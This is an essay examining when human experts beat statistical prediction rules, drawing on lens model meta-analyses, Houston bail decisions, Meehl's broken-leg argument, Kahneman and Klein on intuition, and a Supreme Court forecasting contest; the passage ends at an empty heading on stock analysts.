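Many studies, including Goldberg's, report the parts of the lens model equation. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. The published version (2008) includes 249 tasks from 86 papers. The averages differ sharply between novices and experts.

| | All tasks (259) | Novices (200) | Experts (27) |
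|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the outcome, Re | .79 | .81 | .74 |
| Consistency of the judge, Rs | .80 | .79 | .83 |
| Match between the formulas, G | .81 | .83 | .68 |
| Knowledge beyond the formulas, C | .05 | .03 | .17 |
| Accuracy of the judge | .55 | .56 | .49 |
| Accuracy of the copy, G·Re | .64 | .67 | .51 |

Copies beat novices by a clear margin but barely beat experts. Much of the apparent advantage of copying therefore comes from laboratory tasks in which students learned to predict made-up outcomes from two or three cues. Those tasks also partly explain the low overall C. Many papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for them, reasoning that the experimenters had designed the tasks to make it zero.

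The experts' C of .17 is hard to reconcile with an older claim by Dawes and colleagues that the part of a judgment no weighted sum can reproduce is consistently unrelated to accuracy. Among experts, that part seems to have some value, but it isn't clear how much of the value comes from clever use of the cues. C averaged .13 in tasks where the judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and .03 where the researchers supplied them, so some judges were probably using information that the researchers had not recorded.

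Experts faced different and less predictable tasks than novices, so their lower G doesn't mean that expertise makes people worse. After allowing for differences in Re and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at matching the right weights.

A second meta-analysis, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013), shows the differences between professions more clearly. It covered 31 studies in which the judges got no feedback during the task. Before correction for measurement error, the average G was .63 and the average Rs was .77. Expert weather forecasters had a G of .92 and an Rs of .95, so a copy could hardly improve on them. Professionals who predicted violence or read lie detector charts had an Rs of .85 but a G of only .17. They were consistent, but the policy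 they followed had little to do with what predicted the outcome, so a copy would repeat their mistake.

That .17 may be too low. In two of the four studies behind it, the judges predicted violence among 40 psychiatric patients from 19 recorded facts. If the researchers fitted a formula to all 19, pure noise would have seemed to explain 19/39, or 49 percent, of the variation. A third study had 33 prisoners and 17 facts. No sensible judge could match weights that come largely from luck. But the professionals' raw accuracy, which does not depend on any fitted formula, averaged only .10.

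### Where the errors come from

The equation locates errors without explaining them. Inconsistency is the easiest error to understand, since anyone who judges hundreds of files will be tired or distracted for some of them. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of .78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same material. By a standard formula, noise of that size cuts accuracy by about 12 percent. A psychologist with an accuracy of .28 would reach about .32 without the noise, close to what Goldberg's copies achieved.

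Experts weight data poorly partly because the measures are in different units. Dawes describes one applicant with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. To compare them, an admissions officer needs to know how widely each measure varies among applicants and how well each predicts success, and most admissions officers know neither.

Vivid information can also distract experts from dull information. In a Pennsylvania study that Dawes and colleagues describe, parole interviewers rated prisoners' prospects and their risk of committing new crimes. None of the ratings correlated more than .06 with how the parolees did over the next year. A formula using the type of offense, the number of past convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of .22. This is also weak, but better than the interviewers managed with the same three facts available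 to them.

Another error is to neglect the base rate, meaning how common an outcome is overall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 psychiatric patients become violent, and a warning sign appears in 80 percent of the violent patients and 20 percent of the others. The sign will appear in 40 violent patients and 190 peaceful ones, so only 17 percent of the patients who show it will become violent. A clinician who judges mainly by how well a patient fits the picture of a violent person will estimate a far higher risk.

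Experience can strengthen this mistake. After an assault, the staff review the patient's file and usually find the sign, because four out of five violent patients had it. They don't review the files of the 190 patients who had the sign but were not violent. Someone who already knows the outcome can search a person's whole life for a cause that fits, and Dawes and colleagues argue that people confuse this ability to explain an outcome with the ability to predict it.

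However, neglect of base rates can't explain the psychologists' low validity coefficients on the MMPI profiles. Meehl had every psychologist spread the ratings over the 11 steps in a fixed pattern, and such errors don't affect the validity coefficient anyway. They lower hit rates and make stated probabilities less accurate.

Many experts also never learn how their predictions turned out. Patients move away or see another doctor, and few therapists check on former clients years later. Those who do may remember their original forecast as better than it was. Even learning the outcomes may not be enough, since Goldberg's psychologists still did worse than the rule after getting feedback. A good prediction can turn out wrong by chance, so a single outcome teaches little about how much weight each piece of data deserves.

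Karelaia and Hogarth's review of learning experiments supports this. People improved most when experimenters told them how the cues were related to the outcome. Their score for G times Rs rose by .35, compared with .17 for people who learned only the outcomes. The first group started lower and had more room to improve, but after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for that, explaining the cues still helped and reporting outcomes did not.

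Sometimes a prediction changes the outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers will tip badly, serves them carelessly and gets a small tip. Similarly, an admissions officer may take a student's success as proof of good judgment when the program produced much of that success. Because such predictions seem to come true, experts become more confident in their judgment even though it hasn't improved.

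The reverse can make experts look worse than they are. If psychiatric ward staff expect a patient to become violent, they may prevent the violence by watching him closely or medicating him. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this defense of the clinicians in one of the violence studies, because a new excuse for every study is less convincing than one explanation for them all. That is a fair general reply, but the defense is quite plausible for ward violence, and it is another reason to be careful with the low scores of the professionals who predicted violence.

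### Bail judges in Houston

Most lens model studies are decades old and small. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a related question about 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. After a hearing, a magistrate either recommends a personal bond, which releases the defendant without upfront payment, or sets money bail. The 21 magistrates gave a personal bond in 17.5 percent of cases.

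Manchanda and colleagues used small decision trees instead of weighted sums. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. For each magistrate, they generated every tree that reproduced the decisions about as well as the best one. About 18 percent of all decisions fit none of these trees, and the share for individual magistrates ranged from 2 to 33 percent. They set those cases aside and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85 percent of them.

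Removing the cases that no good tree can explain makes the magistrates look more rule-like than they are, because it is bound to improve the fit. Before the removal, the best trees matched between about 60 and 99 percent of decisions, depending on the magistrate, so some magistrates clearly follow something close to a short rule, but others don't.

The magistrates also don't follow the same rule. Age mattered for all 21, but the other important facts varied, and a decision tree that imitated one magistrate often failed to predict another's decisions. When Manchanda and colleagues paired similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. They call the second figure close to random guessing, but the right benchmark depends on how often each magistrate refuses a personal bond. Two magistrates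 who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree 71 percent of the time. By that standard, even 76 percent is unimpressive. However, cases that look similar in the database may have differed in ways that were apparent in court.

The decisions that fit no tree are this study's closest equivalent to the leftovers in the lens model. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation every time. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details at the hearing that weren't in the database. For example, two defendants might both be charged with family assault when one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. People who look for a reason in a magistrate's notes will often find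 one, so some of the 100 explanations may be wrong. Still, much of the apparent inconsistency in the data may be a response to facts that weren't recorded there. The study did not follow the defendants after their release, so we don't know whether responding to those facts improved the decisions.

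## Under what conditions should an expert beat the algorithm?

In principle, an expert who knows a rule should never do worse than the rule, because she can follow it in nearly every case and depart from it only when she knows better. She would then match the rule on ordinary cases and beat it on the exceptions.

This argument assumes that she can tell which cases are the exceptions. Suppose a rule gives the right yes-or-no answer in 75 of 100 cases, and the expert overrides it in 20 by giving the opposite answer. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the rule was wrong in 12 of the 20 cases, she corrects 12 mistakes and creates 8, so accuracy rises to 79 percent. If it was wrong in only 8, she corrects 8 and creates 12, and accuracy falls to 71 percent. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks.

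Improving on a rule by overriding it is hard when the rule is wrong in only 25 of 100 cases. An expert who overrides it in 20 cases at random will correct about 5 mistakes and spoil about 15 correct answers, which lowers accuracy from 75 to 65 percent. If she corrects 8 mistakes, she has some real insight into where the rule fails, but accuracy still falls to 71 percent. To break even, she needs a warning sign that is three times as common among the rule's mistakes (10 of 25, or 40 percent) as among its correct answers (10 of 75, or 13 percent). If the rule were right 90 percent of the time, the sign would have to be nine times as common among its mistakes. With more than two possible answers, the expert has to do better still, since she may replace one wrong answer with another.

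### Choosing by confidence

An expert who must decide which answers to change will probably go by how sure she feels, but this can go wrong even when everyone's confidence is well founded. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered two or more judges who give well-calibrated estimates of the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. They proved that any fixed method of turning these estimates into one answer, such as averaging them or trusting the most confident judge, will in some situations be less accurate than the worst judge, unless it practically always follows the same judge.

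In a made-up example, a rule and a doctor both estimate the chance that each of 150 patients is ill.

| Patients | Rule's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Number actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 20 | 60% | 20% | 20 |
| 20 | 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 10 |

The rule and the doctor are both calibrated. The rule gives 50 patients a 60 percent chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It gives the other 100 a 20 percent chance, and 20 of them are ill. The same figures hold for the doctor. If each answers "ill" whenever the estimate is above one half, each is right about 110 patients, or 73 percent. When they disagree, the 20 percent estimate is more confident than the 60 percent one because it is further from one half. Trusting the more confident judge means declaring 40 sick patients healthy, and accuracy drops to 90 out of 150, or 60 percent. Averaging the two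 estimates leads to the same answers. The doctor's 20 percent is correct on average for the patients she gives it to, but far too low for those to whom the rule gives 60 percent.

The example is contrived, and the theorem does not predict that real experts will do this badly. Someone with records of past disagreements would soon notice that these patients are always ill, and that most patients with two estimates of 60 percent are healthy. Acting on both facts would give the right answer for 140 of the 150. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful combinations depend either on judges who make their errors independently or on such records, which an expert lacks if she has never counted how her disagreements with a rule turned out.

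The theorem leaves one safe exception, which is that following a calibrated judge can't do harm when she is completely certain. A hospital could therefore let a rule decide and ask doctors to correct only its obvious mistakes. But people who feel certain are often wrong. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 10,000 to 1 or higher, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time. These were not experts working in their own field, but Bishop and Trout report that physicists and economists have also been overconfident in theirs.

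### The limit set by the data

There is also a limit on what anyone can achieve with a given set of case data. Call the data X and the outcome Y, with Y = 1 if a parolee commits a new crime and Y = 0 if he does not. The best possible prediction from X is E[Y|X], the average outcome among all people with the same data, which here is the share who reoffend. For any prediction f(X), the average squared error is

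E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

Splitting Y − f(X) into (Y − E[Y|X]) + (E[Y|X] − f(X)) and squaring gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, among people with identical files, E[Y|X] − f(X) is constant and the differences between Y and its average cancel. The term E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] comes from differences between people with identical files, so nobody who has only the file can reduce it. The remaining term, E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²], is never negative and is zero only if the prediction equals E[Y|X].

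For a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to answer yes whenever E[Y|X] is above one half. Suppose the files sort 100 parolees into two groups of 50, and 35 people in the high-risk group reoffend, compared with 10 in the low-risk group. Predicting that everyone in the high-risk group will reoffend and nobody in the low-risk group will gives 35 + 40 = 75 correct answers. If an interviewer who has only the files overrides 20 of the high-risk predictions, she will be right about 6 of them on average, because 30 percent of that group do not reoffend, and accuracy will fall to 67 percent. She may beat the policy by luck on one set of parolees, but not over thousands.

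In the long run, an expert can win only if she has side information that distinguishes between people with identical files, or if the rule falls short of E[Y|X] and she comes closer to it. Rules fall short when their designers had too few past cases, chose the wrong type of formula, aimed at the wrong outcome, or worked from a population that has since changed. Background knowledge can help an expert interpret an unusual fact or notice that a rule is out of date, but it does not distinguish between identical files.

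Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted in 1989 that clinicians might in principle beat a formula by reasoning from theory, by allowing for rare events or unequal consequences that the formula ignores, or by recognizing complicated patterns among the cues.

### Broken legs

The standard example of a rare event comes from Meehl, who discussed it at length in a 1957 article on when clinicians should use their heads instead of the formula. A sociologist has an equation that gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the equation. It has no term for a broken leg because none of the 750 people in the sociologist's samples had one.

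Meehl doubted that the exceptions clinicians see are usually like a broken leg, which is a clear exception for four reasons. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken. Everybody agrees, from vast experience, that a broken leg keeps people at home. It does so whatever the person's age, profession or personality, so there is no need to consider how it interacts with the other facts. And the inference requires only common sense, not a disputed theory. These conditions don't hold when a therapist expects a client to quit treatment because a dream revealed hidden hostility. Another therapist might read the dream differently, and nobody has counted how often such dreams come before quitting. A hostile client with a supportive wife might stay anyway. The prediction also rests on a theory of dreams that many psychologists reject. Meehl advised overruling the formula if the situation is as clear as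 a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

Broken legs add little to overall accuracy if they are rare. Suppose 2 of the 100 cases contain a decisive fact that makes the rule wrong. An expert who spots both and follows the rule in every other case raises accuracy from 75 percent to 77. But each time she mistakenly sees a broken leg in an ordinary case, she loses about half a correct answer on average, since the rule is right in three out of four of those cases. Four such mistakes cancel her gain. According to Bishop and Trout, experts in studies that let them overrule a formula found more broken legs than there were.

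But Meehl was writing about psychotherapy in the 1950s, and other fields have clearer exceptions. A doctor may learn that a patient has taken a drug that distorts a blood test. Some of the Houston magistrates knew about charges in another county that were missing from the database. Facts like these come close to meeting all of Meehl's conditions. Designers can add any one kind of fact to a rule once somebody has identified it, but there may be far too many kinds to list in advance.

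### How much is context worth?

The surgeon Atul Gawande has made this last point about broken legs, writing that no formula can allow for the infinite range of exceptional events. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) quote him and build a mathematical model to find out how much such events should matter. In the model, a list of yes-or-no facts describes each person and determines the outcome. Every evaluator has the standard facts, such as lab results. The algorithm also gets a large share of the nonstandard facts, the same ones for every person. A human evaluator gets a smaller share, but one that suits the individual, as when a patient explains her circumstances to a doctor. Iakovlev and Liang favor the human by assuming that the conversation always brings out the best possible facts for that patient. The value of context is the improvement over an evaluator who knows only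 the standard facts.

They prove that the value of context shrinks toward zero, on average, as the number of facts grows. They assume that nobody knows beforehand how the nonstandard facts affect the outcome, and that describing people with more facts does not make the outcome more predictable overall.

With 20 nonstandard facts, there are 2²⁰ possible kinds of people. Suppose the outcome for each kind is an independent random draw with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A human who learns 2 of the facts must average over the 2¹⁸, or 262,144, kinds of people who share them, and that average typically differs from 0 by only about 1/512. There are 211 ways to choose up to two facts, but even the most favorable choice shifts the estimate by less than 0.01 on average. An algorithm with 18 of the facts averages over only four kinds of people, so its estimates typically differ from 0 by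 about 1/2. As the list of facts gets longer, the human has more sets to choose from, but the information in each set shrinks much faster than the number of sets grows.

Iakovlev and Liang calculate that if the human sees 10 percent of the facts and the algorithm sees 90 percent, a patient who wants an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm once there are at least 14 facts in total, given fairly weak conditions on the patient's preferences. But a risk-averse worker whose pay depends on the evaluation should prefer the human, because an evaluator with less information gives less extreme evaluations.

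The model favors the algorithm in one important way. It assumes that both evaluators know exactly what every combination of facts implies, so the algorithm never suffers from a shortage of past cases, even though 18 yes-or-no facts can combine in 262,144 ways. The model also assumes that nobody knows what the nonstandard facts mean, and a broken leg violates that assumption. Iakovlev and Liang acknowledge such exceptions with the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this makes thyroid disease more likely. Context can then be very valuable, as it can when only a handful of facts matter and the patient can mention them all. The thousands of facts that a formula leaves out about a person are therefore a weak argument for the expert unless she knows what some of them mean.

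### Predicting from theory

A doctor who knows that radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid can allow for the Chernobyl patient's history even if the records used to build a rule include no such patient. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought this kind of theory-based prediction could work if the expert knows the important causes, can measure them, and has a theory exact enough to predict the outcome from them. Astronomers meet all three conditions when they predict an eclipse.

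Clinicians who predict violence or success in therapy are in a much weaker position. If a clinician has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the three conditions, and the chances are independent, all three hold only 51 percent of the time, which is barely enough to justify overruling a formula. Theory is also available to designers, who can use it to decide which inputs a rule should have.

Theory is more useful when experts can test their ideas before acting on them. *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)* (Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues, 2008) points to a distinction in Meehl's 1954 book between predicting a patient's future and finding out what is wrong with him. In a one-time prediction, every bad idea makes the result worse, but a therapist exploring a patient's problems can try out a guess, watch the response and drop it if it fails. Meehl thought such guesses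 might be worthwhile even if fewer than half were right. The break-even point of one half therefore applies to final answers, and far less reliable hunches can still help an expert who checks them first.

### When intuition deserves trust

Many experts don't reason from a theory. A fire commander feels that a building is about to collapse, or a nurse feels that a baby is ill, without being able to say why. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure, expected to disagree about intuition. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

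Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

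Quick, clear feedback can mislead an expert who causes the outcomes he predicts. An early twentieth-century physician had a reputation for predicting typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and the patients he suspected did come down with the disease because he was infecting them. For other tasks, there is little to learn. Kahneman and Klein doubt that any public information predicts the future price of an individual stock, since the current price would already reflect it.

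An expert can't tell from her own confidence whether the conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel sure when pieces of information fit together well, and weak, overlapping facts can fit together very well. Kahneman and Klein are more optimistic about experts' ability to notice that a case is unusual. Some physicians realize that a patient's symptoms don't match any familiar disease and start a deliberate search for the cause. Noticing that a case is unusual is a better reason to question a rule than feeling certain, though it doesn't tell the physician how the case will turn out.

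Meeting the two conditions also doesn't guarantee that an expert will beat an algorithm, because a regular environment with good feedback usually provides good data for a formula as well as good training for an expert. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms clearly win at both extremes of predictability. When cues are weak, people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. When the outcome is almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains at airports, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. Goldberg's psychologists, who had plenty of feedback but only weak cues, fit the first case.

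Experts therefore have their best chance when good cues exist but nobody has recorded them. This was true of the nurses until the researchers interviewed them. The researchers then used the cues in a training program for new nurses, and could presumably have put them into a checklist too.

### When the rule falls short

Kahneman and Klein also list the requirements for building a good algorithm. The designers need the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar past cases, and enough benefit to justify the cost. Conditions must also be unlikely to change in ways that make the algorithm obsolete. If any of these requirements isn't met, an expert may be able to beat the algorithm.

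A shortage of past cases is the usual argument for heuristics, which are simple shortcuts that ignore some of the information. Katsikopoulos and colleagues discuss one called take-the-best. To judge whether Nuremberg or Leipzig has more inhabitants, a person starts with the most reliable cue, say whether the city has a university. Both do, so she moves on to the next cue, a soccer team. In their example only Nuremberg has one, so she picks Nuremberg and ignores everything else. (Leipzig is in fact the larger city today, so the shortcut isn't foolproof.)

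In computer simulations, take-the-best has sometimes predicted better than regression, the standard method for fitting weights. Regression can't do better if each cue's weight is larger than the weights of all less important cues combined. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for instance, a difference on the top cue always outweighs the other two, so the weighted sum and take-the-best pick the same city. If the cues differ enough in reliability and are independent for objects with the same true value, no method can do better. Take-the-best also tends to beat equal weights when only a few of the cue values are known.

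Similar shortcuts exist in medicine. One uses two yes-or-no questions to decide whether a child with pneumonia should get macrolides, a type of antibiotic. The doctor prescribes them only if the child has had a fever for more than two days and is older than three years. This rule identified 72 percent of the children at high risk of the relevant infection, compared with 75 percent for a scoring system based on regression. Those figures don't show how many other children each method would have treated needlessly.

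Another series of questions, for heart disease, did better than regression. Katsikopoulos and colleagues write that both methods caught almost all the sick patients and that the questions had a much lower "false negative rate". They must mean the rate of false alarms, because two methods that catch almost all the sick patients can't differ much in how many they miss.

These results support simple methods more than they support experts, because a shortcut that has been written down is a rule a clerk can follow. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suspect that clinicians may not use such shortcuts. People who have to justify their decisions tend to consider more information, and without good feedback they can't learn which cue to consult first. An expert could beat a formula fitted to 40 cases if she had learned the right order of cues elsewhere and stuck to it, but the formula's designers could avoid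 this problem by weighting the cues equally.

An expert can also beat a rule that has the wrong form. Suppose an outcome is good if two yes-or-no facts match and bad if they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither fact predicts anything by itself, so a weighted sum is useless, while an expert who knows the pattern is always right. Iakovlev and Liang mention a less extreme case, in which a patient's fasting may change what dizziness and an electrolyte imbalance mean.

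Users of the MMPI expected to beat the algorithm by recognizing patterns, but they did not. The experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, however, seemed to know something that weighted sums could not express. If an expert can describe a pattern, designers can add it to the formula, and with enough past cases an algorithm can find it without her help. So she keeps this advantage only if the pattern is real and the designers had too little data to find it or never looked for it.

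The population may also change after the designers have finished. For example, a lender might fit a formula during years of steady employment, and then the largest factory in town might close. A local loan officer would know at once, while the designers might have to wait for defaults before they could update the weights. But the loan officer's experience comes from the same good years, so she would have to guess how much worse things will get. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise algorithms and watch for changes like this, but they also warn that operators become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

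An expert may choose better than a formula that accurately predicts the wrong outcome. A university may want students who will do original research but have records only of their grades, so its formula predicts grades. A professor who is good at recognizing research talent could choose better students than the formula and still lose to it in a test scored on grades. Her ability would be hard to verify, because if the designers had a good measure of research talent, they could have built the formula to predict that instead.

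A rule designed to get as many answers right as possible also has the wrong goal if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose missing a heart attack is 20 times as bad as admitting a patient who isn't having one. Admission then makes sense whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 21. If a doctor admits 20 patients whom the rule would have sent home, and 2 of them are having heart attacks, the share of correct decisions in a group of 100 falls from 75 to 59 percent. But her 18 needless admissions do less harm than missing those 2 heart attacks, which would be as bad as 40 needless admissions.

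In a blog post, MacIver (2011) recommends allowing overrides only in this direction. Doctors could admit extra patients but could not send home anyone the rule admits, so even a doctor with terrible judgment could not increase the number of missed heart attacks. The scheme requires spare beds, and a hospital might do as well by lowering the rule's cutoff until 20 more patients qualified. The doctor improves on the rule only if the 20 patients she picks include more heart attacks than the next 20 in the rule's ranking.

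## Where has wider knowledge helped experts, and where has it not?

Experts clearly won only 8 of the 136 studies in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues. In seven of those eight, they had more data about the cases than the algorithm did. But they also had more data in most of the studies that they lost or drew, so having more data was usually not enough for them to win.

### The eight exceptions

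Two of the exceptions date from 1965 and involve projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous images. Gardner Lindzey compared a psychologist with a formula at identifying homosexual men from the stories they told about a set of pictures. Klinger and Roth studied the diagnosis of schizophrenia from inkblots. An expert interpreting such a test can read everything the subject said, while a formula uses only a tally of signs chosen in advance, so the expert has an advantage if those signs leave out something important. Meehl called Lindzey's result the first good example of an expert beating a formula, but Goldberg disputed it three years later.

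A third exception is a 1982 test of INTERNIST-1, an early AI program for diagnosis in internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers ran it on 19 difficult published hospital cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of the 43 (58 percent), the hospital's clinicians found 28 (65 percent), and the physicians who discussed the cases in print found 35 (81 percent). The clinicians' lead of three diagnoses could easily be luck, but the discussants' lead of ten is harder to attribute to chance. Somebody had to translate each case into the program's fixed list of findings, and unlike a good physician, the program could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared. The result largely reflects the limits of 1982 software and is very weak evidence of what computers can do in medicine now.

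Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians could specialize, but they saw no pattern in the eight exceptions, which came from different fields and different kinds of clinicians. In all three of the exceptions described here, the case material was hard to turn into inputs for an algorithm, though that may be a coincidence.

Grove and Meehl attribute the experts' eight clear wins in 136 studies to a mixture of luck and extra data. Luck could account for most of them. Suppose an algorithm is right in 65 percent of cases and an expert in 60 percent, and their mistakes are independent. In a study of 50 cases, the expert would still beat the algorithm by at least 10 percentage points about 7 percent of the time. At that rate, experts would clearly win nine or ten of 136 studies. The real studies varied in size, and experts and algorithms tend to get the same easy cases right, which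 leaves less room for luck. Still, a handful of expert wins is roughly what one would expect even if experts never had a real advantage.

Experts had extra data in seven of the eight studies, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. If they had extra data in 60 percent of all 136 studies, eight studies picked at random would include at least seven such studies about 11 percent of the time. If they had it in 75 percent, this would happen about 37 percent of the time.

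Extra data made no significant difference across the whole collection, and the 1941 electroshock study illustrates how little it could help. The study compared the 30-item scale with the psychiatric staff, who predicted each patient's response at a diagnostic conference before treatment began. Grove and Meehl give the results for 343 patients in five outcome groups, and the scale was more accurate in every group. Overall, it classified about 81 percent of the patients correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the psychiatrists. The staff did much worse even though they also judged how the treatment had turned out, which probably biased the verdicts toward their own forecasts.

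The average over all 136 studies could still hide particular kinds of data that help a great deal, such as a physical examination.

### When only the expert knows the context

Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental versus statistical prediction*, proposed that whether people or statistical models predict better depends on how much contextual information is available and whether both have it. They also argued that the two have different strengths, so combining their predictions can improve accuracy.

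A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose the recorded facts about a group of job applicants account for 30 percent of the variation in their later performance, context for another 20 percent, and luck for the rest, with all three unrelated. The formula and the expert both give ideal weights to the information they receive, but the expert is inconsistent, which adds random variation to her predictions equal to the variation that comes from the recorded facts. The validity coefficients are then as follows.

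| Who has the context | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | .55 | .39 |
| Only the expert | .55 | .56 |
| Both | .71 | .56 |

Without the context, the expert clearly loses to the formula because she is inconsistent. If only she has the context, it just makes up for her inconsistency, and she and the formula practically tie. If someone records the context and adds it to the formula, she is far behind again. If the context accounted for 10 percent of the variation instead of 20, she would reach only .48 and lose even if only she had it.

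When only the expert has the context, the best prediction is a weighted average of 60 percent formula and 40 percent expert. It reaches .62, better than either alone. An organization that tested the two against each other, found a tie and kept only the cheaper one would miss this improvement.

Researchers in different fields may have formed such different opinions of experts because experts in some fields know things that the data leave out. In business forecasting, for example, a sales manager may know about a coming promotion that is not in the past sales figures. *Interaction of Judgemental and Statistical Forecasting Methods*, a review from 1991, concluded that informed experts forecast better than many researchers had claimed, and that how to combine judgment and statistics is a more worthwhile question than which is better.

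### Legal scholars and the Supreme Court

Few experts have had as much extra information as the lawyers who tried to predict the United States Supreme Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002. For *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004), Martin, Quinn and colleagues recruited 71 academics and 12 appellate attorneys, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert predicted one or more cases in their own field before oral argument, and usually three experts predicted each case separately. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and could consult anything else they liked.

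Their opponent was a statistical model that used six facts about each case:

- which circuit (regional appeals court) it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, such as an employer or the federal government
- the type of respondent
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

Martin and colleagues built the model from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. The model used two decision trees to predict whether the justices would be unanimous. If not, it used nine more, one for each justice, to predict their votes.

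The model's six facts were the same for two cases about the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, one involving the law school and the other the undergraduate program. Its tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor therefore predicted that she would vote to reverse the lower court in both, but she did so only in the undergraduate case. A lawyer could see that the undergraduate program gave minority applicants a fixed number of points and the law school did not, but this difference was not among the six facts.

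The model nevertheless predicted the outcome correctly in 51 of 68 cases, or 75 percent, while the experts got 59 percent of their 171 predictions right. The experts did slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, with 67.9 percent correct compared with 66.7 percent for the model.

The experts could predict more votes correctly than the algorithm but fewer outcomes because a single vote can decide a case. When the Court splits five to four, someone who predicts every vote but the deciding one correctly will still name the wrong winner. O'Connor often cast the deciding vote, and the experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's. They were most accurate for the most liberal and most conservative justices. More than two-thirds of their survey responses rated the justices' policy preferences as important, but those preferences are a poor guide to how a justice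 in the middle will vote.

The experts may also have neglected the base rate. The Court usually reverses well over half of the decisions it reviews, often around two-thirds, so predicting a reversal every time would probably have beaten the experts' 59 percent accuracy.

Combining the experts' opinions closes part of the gap. The majority of the experts on a case was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, a success rate of 66 percent. In the other seven cases, there were only two experts and they disagreed. If we assume that a third expert would have settled those cases at about the usual rate of success, the difference between the model and the majority could well be due to chance. The 59 percent is the relevant figure for a client who consults one lawyer, but a law firm could have several lawyers vote.

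The experts' legal knowledge did help in one area, which Martin and colleagues call judicial power and which consisted mostly of technical disputes about procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, for example, the question was whether the wording of a statute prevented a defendant from moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would unanimously uphold the lower court, while the model predicted a five-to-four reversal. Political preferences have little bearing on such a question, and someone who has read the statute and the earlier cases may know the answer. There were only eight judicial power cases, so the experts' success there might not last.

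Large majorities of the experts said that the circuit and the types of petitioner and respondent, three of the model's six inputs, were unimportant to their predictions. This is understandable, because lawyers think about why a court should decide a case one way, and the circuit is not a legal argument. But the circuit may still help predict the decision, because the Court chooses which cases to hear and may tend to choose cases from certain circuits when it wants to correct them.

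The experts could read everything and use any tools they wanted, while the model had only six facts about each case. Their background knowledge also differed, since the experts knew the law and the model gave equal weight to all 628 past decisions, which no lawyer could do from memory. The model used none of the experts' predictions, and the experts on a case did not discuss theirs with one another, so the predictions were probably independent. The model predicted outcomes better despite having far less information about each case, which is strong evidence that much of what the experts knew did not help them.

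But the contest covers only a single term. According to WashU's *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*, the organizers did not repeat the expert panel the following year, mainly because of the cost and complexity. The forecasts they first put online also contained a programming error, and the published results use the corrected ones. The correction changed how the program read the trees and not the trees themselves, but a forecast corrected later is not quite as convincing as one that was right from the start.

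### Stock analysts

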